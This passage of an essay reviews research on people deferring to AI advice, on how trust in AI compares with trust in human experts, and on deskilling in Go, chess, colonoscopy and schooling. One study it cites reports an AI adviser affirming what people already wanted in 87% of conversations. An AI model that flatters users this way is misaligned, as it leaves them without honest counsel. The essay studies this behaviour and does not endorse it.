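Shaw and Nave measured surrender on puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Across the three studies, people surrendered in 73.2% of these cases and offloaded in 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

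This measure is based on people's answers, so it is only indirect evidence of how much they thought. It would count someone as having surrendered if she worked out for herself that the spoon cost £1 and then found that the chatbot agreed, but it would miss someone who pasted in the puzzle and copied a correct answer without reading it. The experiments are good evidence that the chatbot often determined people's answers, but weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking.

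Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. People who had used ordinary chatbots had good reason to expect the right answer to a short puzzle. Deference seems reasonable when it depends on how good the source is. The person then has some grounds for expecting a good answer to this kind of question and would stop deferring if she lost them, whereas someone who surrenders would continue anyway.

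Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people's reliance depends on the source in this way. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9. In one experiment, 203 students then discussed five of their answers with an AI adviser. The instructions warned them that it might be wrong and told them to think critically. On the first four questions, the adviser argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of, with an average confidence of 95%.

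Students who were told the correct answer after each conversation took the adviser's record into account. When the adviser had been right on the first four questions, 67% of them gave up their correct answer to the fifth, compared with 21% when it had been wrong on all four. Among students who were not told the answers, 38% gave up their correct answer after four right answers from the adviser and 48% after four wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

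The 67% probably reflects the most reasonable behaviour in the experiment, even though it looks like surrender. These students had seen the adviser be right four times out of four, including twice when they had been very sure of the opposite. Laplace's rule, an old way of estimating a success rate from a short record, gives such an adviser about a five in six chance of being right next time. The students' own confident answers had been right only twice in four attempts. They went wrong on the fifth question because the researchers had arranged for the previously reliable adviser to give a wrong answer.

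The students without feedback had much less evidence to rely on, yet more than four in ten gave up an answer they had been almost certain of. They seem closer to surrender, although they had at least heard an argument. Their situation is also more common, since people often ask about things they can't check for years, such as pensions and careers.

### The same advice from a person

Shaw and Nave did not test how participants responded to the same answers from a human expert, so their experiments can't show that people surrender more to a chatbot than they would to a maths teacher. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says AI differs from a human expert in its breadth, constant availability and confident tone, but the experiments did not test whether these differences lead to surrender.

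Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether people prefer advice from humans or machines. An influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, while a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that they preferred a machine's advice (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* to find out when each happens. People preferred AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by half a standard deviation. For example, they tend to favour AI for detecting fraud but humans for therapy and job interviews.

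Greater ability alone didn't make people prefer AI, which is some evidence against the prediction that they will defer on nearly everything. But these attitudes are changing. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a modest average aversion to AI that had almost disappeared in the most recent years. People may also see less need for a human to recognise their circumstances once a chatbot remembers what they told it last month.

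A direct test of the comparison with experts needs the same advice under different labels. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts for an imaginary city and then revise them after seeing a recommended number. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the number to 1 for adopting it, people gave it a weight of about 0.55 whether it supposedly came from a human expert or a personal AI assistant. The weight was 0.65 for an organisation's own AI system, but the estimates were too uncertain for that difference to mean much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment that gave people equivalent advice labelled as human or AI, and found that they changed their minds by similar amounts with either label.

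Whether guidance is labelled as coming from AI or from humans may matter more to some people than to others. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, with guidance that was right half the time. People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at the task when they thought the guidance came from AI, while trust in humans made no difference among those who thought it came from humans. These humans were not experts, so the result bears less directly on the comparison with deference to experts.

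*Learning from an Unknown DGP* points out a drawback of tests like these, which is that a human adviser whose advice looks just like an AI system's isn't a typical human adviser. Real experts and chatbots differ in how much they write, how quickly they reply and what they get wrong, and some experiments preserve these differences. In a laboratory study summarised in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a fake news article a human had written. They relied on ChatGPT more than on fellow students, but in sessions held in 2025 they relied on linguistics experts more than on ChatGPT. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) similarly reports that people found health advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI, though the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it.

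AI does better against people with no special knowledge. Jones and colleagues had either GPT-5 or another participant argue for an assigned answer, without telling decision-makers which it was. Decision-makers chose the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it rarely made false statements when arguing for a true answer. Human advisers made false statements in about a third of such conversations, including one claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

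People can also think highly of an AI adviser without doing anything differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. The researchers truthfully told people which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those talking to a person believed it. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. One explanation is that the AI affirmed what people already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human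 advisers, and so gave them little reason to change their minds.

These studies suggest that people treat a single piece of advice from AI much as they treat advice from a competent person, and that they give a recognised expert's advice at least as much weight. This supports the comparison with experts, but only for advice people have already received. Most of the experiments supplied the advice, so they don't measure how often people would seek it. A café owner might give her accountant's advice and a chatbot's equal weight, but consult the chatbot far more often.

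### Seeing the machine's reasons

Many AI systems now show users a version of their reasoning, or at least a summary with labels such as "analysing" and "evaluating". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this can lead to deference in two stages. First, because the steps resemble human thought, people come to see the system as able to reason for them. Second, whether they defer to it depends on whether they also think it knows more than they do, just as people want someone with medical knowledge to calculate a dose of medicine.

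The paper recommends actively discouraging people from asking AI models for reasons, partly because explanations can create unwarranted trust. It cites research in which an explanation made people trust an AI system even though the explanation's content was random. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't claim that visible reasoning necessarily increases deference.

Experiments with actual arguments have produced more mixed results. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not it came with reasons. On factual questions, reasons seem to matter a great deal. In the experiment with the fifth question, Jones and colleagues gave another 217 students a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" in place of a conversation. The hint persuaded only 17% of them to give up their correct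 answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

The earlier questions, however, are evidence against the recommendation. Among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, conversations persuaded 81% when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. For bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation made people much more likely to accept right answers and only somewhat more likely to accept wrong ones. Without any reasons to examine, students couldn't tell good advice from bad. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and a conversation offers more than reasons, so the comparison needs repeating. But it suggests that hiding an AI system's reasons would reduce deference partly by making people ignore good advice.

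None of these experiments showed people a reasoning model's steps as it worked, so the effect of seeing those steps remains unknown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like features cause surrender.

### How much people give up

Premise 3 is partly true already. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult an adviser with one click, but didn't on nearly half of the puzzles, and 170 of the 485 people in Study 2 used it once or not at all. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, people who saw recommendations from two AI systems still gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. Outside the laboratory, people seem to check very little. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source,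 although people looking up something simple, such as a museum's closing time, have little reason to.

The people who deferred least to AI trusted it less, enjoyed thinking more and did better on an intelligence test. In Shaw and Nave's combined data, someone one standard deviation above average in trust in AI had more than four times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. Someone equally far above average in enjoyment of thinking had roughly half the average person's odds, and someone that far above average in intelligence had odds nearly two-thirds lower than average. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoyed thinking were harder to persuade.

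Intelligence probably protected people because they could solve the puzzles themselves. It would protect them much less from the mistakes of a system that worked on problems no human could solve.

Time pressure made people more likely to defer, while bonuses with feedback made them less likely to. Information about the AI's accuracy also helped. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people trying to detect lies did worse with a poor AI adviser than they would have alone, until they learned how poor it was.

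Feedback reduced deference when the advice was bad and increased it when the advice was good. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students were more likely to follow an adviser with a perfect record if they knew about the record (67% compared with 38%). If an AI system were right 999 times in 1,000, people given prompt, accurate feedback would learn to stop checking it. The same feedback that now protects people from unreliable chatbots would therefore make premise 3 more likely to hold for an excellent one.

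Enjoyment of thinking might be more durable, because it doesn't depend on the machine being wrong. In Study 1, people who got more enjoyment from thinking consulted the chatbot less. But the effect was not large, and in Study 2 it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

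## Loss of skill: what happens where machines already surpass people

People who defer to AI might still be able to reason without it, just as people who take the lift can usually still climb the stairs. The claim that they would lose the ability depends on people losing skills they don't use. Chess, Go, medicine and schools provide some evidence, because people in all four have used machines that do part of the work better than they can.

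A skill can go three ways when a better machine arrives:

- **It fades.** A translator lets software write her first drafts for five years and then finds that she struggles to write one herself.
- **People never learn it.** Her nephew, who has used the software since his first day in the job, has never written a first draft.
- **It changes.** Her colleague studies the software's drafts, notices what they do better than his, and improves his own.

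### Players got better

Chess engines could already beat the best humans when DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals have not become worse at either game.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions once such programs existed. The players also made more moves nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

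The timing suggests that players improved because of AI rather than for some other reason, such as better coaching. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises research in which the quality of professional Go moves stayed fairly flat until a free AI program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in under two years. The paper also describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to the program during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers may have had less time to practise, but comparing them with their peers still gives better evidence than only comparing play before and after the program came out.

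Bilalić and his co-authors analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players. The quality of play rose steadily over four decades, but the newest engines, which use neural networks, had made no clear difference to the very best players by 2021. Ordinary tournament players may have gained more. Their ratings hardly changed, but a rating only measures how a player does against other rated players, so it would stay the same if everyone improved together.

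Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, avoided this problem by counting draws, which are more common between strong players. In 3.9 million games, the share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it, and the rise was similar when the same two people met again. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and those rated 1700 drew about as often as players rated 1906 had. A free neural-network engine came out in September 2020, which fits the timing. But they could not see the moves or who used an engine, and many people also had more time for chess during the pandemic.

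This evidence counts against the idea that access to a better reasoner is enough to make people worse. It does not test whether people lose skills they do not use, because the players kept using theirs.

### Reasoning or remembering?

A chess professional can play better by understanding more or by memorising the moves an engine would play. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that a strong move does not show how the player arrived at it.

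Some of the improvement in Go probably comes from memorization. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 professional moves with an AI program's solutions. Players improved most in the opening, and their moves matched the program's suggestions more often. The opening is the easiest part to prepare in advance, because every game starts from the same empty board. *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* describes an analysis of 69,974 games, which found that professionals adopted new opening patterns but played less varied moves, as one would expect if they were all learning from the same source. The new moves that Shin and colleagues counted may also have been memorized, since a move can be new to human play and still come from a machine.

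The middle of the game is a better test, because the players have usually reached a position that neither has seen before. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled games are, meaning how much the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. In an entangled position, one move can affect several fights at once. Professionals since 2016 have let more entanglement build up than earlier professionals did, which brings their games closer to those of strong programs. General improvement wouldn't explain this change, because higher-ranked players have less entangled games than lower-ranked ones.

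AI can't be the whole explanation, though, because the change began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still well below professional level. It sped up after AlphaGo. Professionals still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. So professionals seem to have learned to enter more difficult positions without learning to handle them as well as a machine does. This looks more like a change in how they reason than memorisation, since a player who has memorised an opening still has to think for herself when it ends.

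### Why people still play

A chess engine can win any game a person could win, but spectators want to see what two people will do, and players want to beat each other or find good moves themselves. Tournaments therefore ban engines during play. Players who train with an engine must compete without it, and they lose if their own skill has faded.

Employers usually want the result, so a firm that needs its accounts done has no reason to ban the software, and an accountant earns nothing extra for being able to add up long columns unaided. Chess players compete without the engines they practise with, but most workers would use the machine on the job and might never practise at all. Chess players also learn quickly and exactly where they went wrong, because the engine can score every move. A manager who hires the wrong person may never find out how the other candidate would have done.

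*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, a study of professional shogi (Japanese chess), suggests that the spread of AI narrowed the gap between players of different natural ability but led players to retire earlier.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Her detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

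*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

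| | Patients | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

If the unaided rate had stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

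But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or the later period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, and unusually high rates often fall by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

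The last row of the table is also odd. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, yet here doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been looking less carefully, whether the AI was on or off.

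If the doctors did get worse, disuse is an unlikely reason. They did about four-fifths as many unaided examinations in the later period as in the earlier one, and a skill built over decades would hardly fade in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but weren't fully using it, and their performance might recover quickly if they knew this was happening.

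In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn from the AI over time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such trials would remove most of the doubts about their result.

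### Pupils who never learned it

Beginners have no skill to lose, so the danger for them is that they never acquire it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised without AI, some with ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints but held back the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with pupils who had no AI:

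| | Practice problems solved | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% more | no difference |

The 17% is a share of the score, so a pupil who would have got 60 marks after practising alone would get about 50 after practising with ChatGPT. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used it as a "crutch". Giving hints instead of answers removed nearly all of the harm. The pupils with hints solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils working alone but gained nothing, so solving a problem with help was evidently a poor sign of having learned how to do it.

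The pupils didn't realise this. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A pupil who thinks she has understood fractions has no reason to put the chatbot away. But four sessions are too few to show whether she would use it differently after a term of bad marks.

Newer findings are mostly similar. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026) adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. One of its researchers worries that the cognitive surrender Shaw and Nave studied may be happening in "writing, science, everything". *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

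Research on online chess suggests that the effect depends on when people ask for help. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 players who could ask an AI to analyse their games afterwards. Those who asked about their failures played better later, while those who asked about their successes played worse. People were far more likely to ask about successes. The players had finished their own thinking before the AI commented, whereas the pupils with ordinary ChatGPT could ask for the answer first. Developers could easily build a tutor that waits for an attempt, but a pupil short of time could use a different chatbot.

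### Fewer people in training

A skill can also disappear because fewer people set out to learn it. In the United States, college enrolment in computer science is declining and companies are hiring fewer entry-level software developers, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). MarketWatch (2026) reports that enrolment has recently fallen sharply after years of growth, at large and small colleges, public and private.

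The students who avoid computing don't seem to have given up on education. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6% from a year earlier. Some may have chosen other demanding subjects, such as engineering, which probably requires about as much reasoning as computing. In Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026), a small survey by a tutoring company, the share of school students most interested in computing fell from 42.3% to 27.9%, while the share most interested in engineering nearly doubled to 23.0%.

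The fall also has causes other than AI and follows a long boom. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions costs, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI. At the University of Tennessee, an example given by MarketWatch, the number of computing undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped sharply to 555, which is still nearly twice the 2015 number. ABC News points out that students in other subjects now want to learn some computing, and they would not appear in these figures.

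Early-career mathematicians are worried too. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and hundreds of other results, so the share might be higher now.

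### What laypeople lost to experts

Laypeople have also lost skills by relying on human experts. A shopkeeper who has given her receipts to an accountant for twenty years probably couldn't fill in her own tax return. Many households once handled illnesses and births for which their descendants would go straight to a hospital. Hardly anyone wants to go back, partly because the experts do these things much better and partly because laypeople used the time this saved to become good at something else.

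Human experts can also narrow what other experts do, and Go professionals were copying stronger players long before machines surpassed them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. In Beheim's data, which cover 118,348 games since 1600, superhuman programs disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly.

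Some of the losses did matter. If the shopkeeper can no longer read her own accounts, she may not notice that her second shop is losing money, or that the accountant is stealing from her. She needed much less skill than he did. She could leave the tax rules to him as long as she could see that sales had gone up while the money in the bank had gone down.

Her loss was also easy to put right, because other people still had the skill. If her accountant retires, she can hire another, and if she wants to learn bookkeeping herself, thousands of people can teach her. Relying on human experts left skills with fewer people, but relying on AI could leave some skills with nobody. If AI took over accountancy and people stopped training for it, there would be nobody to hire when the AI failed. The textbooks would still exist, and a different AI system might be able to teach from them, but training an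 accountant takes years, and she might need her tax return done within months.

### Which skills are worth keeping

The common reason for keeping a skill, that the machine might break down, can be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a hospital uses AI for 9,900 of its 10,000 colonoscopies and the system is down for the other 100. If the doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by six percentage points, they will miss adenomas in about six more of those 100 patients. If AI raises detection 8.1 points above the doctors' former rate, they will find adenomas in about 800 more of the 9,900, so the hospital should accept the loss of skill.

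The result could change if doctors also look less carefully when the AI is on. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 3.1 points below the earlier unaided rate. It is far from certain that inattention caused all of that difference, but if it did, the hospital would miss adenomas in about 300 more of the 9,900 patients. A skill is therefore worth much more if it still improves results while the machine is working than if people need it only as a backup.

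Keeping human skill as a backup matters more when a failure would be sudden and serious, with no time to relearn. If a town's navigation app fails, some deliveries will be late, but if the software that runs its water supply fails, somebody has to know which valves to close that afternoon. A few well-trained people would be enough, so this is a reason for the water company to pay for regular drills, not for everyone in the town to learn the skill.

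Other skills are worth having because people need them to learn something else. A pupil who lets a chatbot do her algebra will find it hard to follow a physics lesson, or to tell whether the chatbot has answered the question she meant to ask. Adults can often give up a skill that children still need to learn. An engineer who uses a calculator for everything still knows roughly how large the answer should be, because she once did such calculations by hand.

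People also keep skills because they want to do the thing themselves. Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, said in 2019 that the program AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style" and that he had enjoyed it. No engine could have had that experience for him. Judgement about how to live may be another such skill, if Aristotle was right that exercising it is part of living well.

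Keeping a skill sometimes harms other people. If the hospital switched off its AI one day in five to keep the doctors in practice, and the AI really raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, about 16 of every 1,000 patients would leave with an adenoma that the doctors would have found with it. Those patients might reasonably object. The doctors could instead practise on recordings of old examinations, with the AI's marks hidden until they had looked for themselves.
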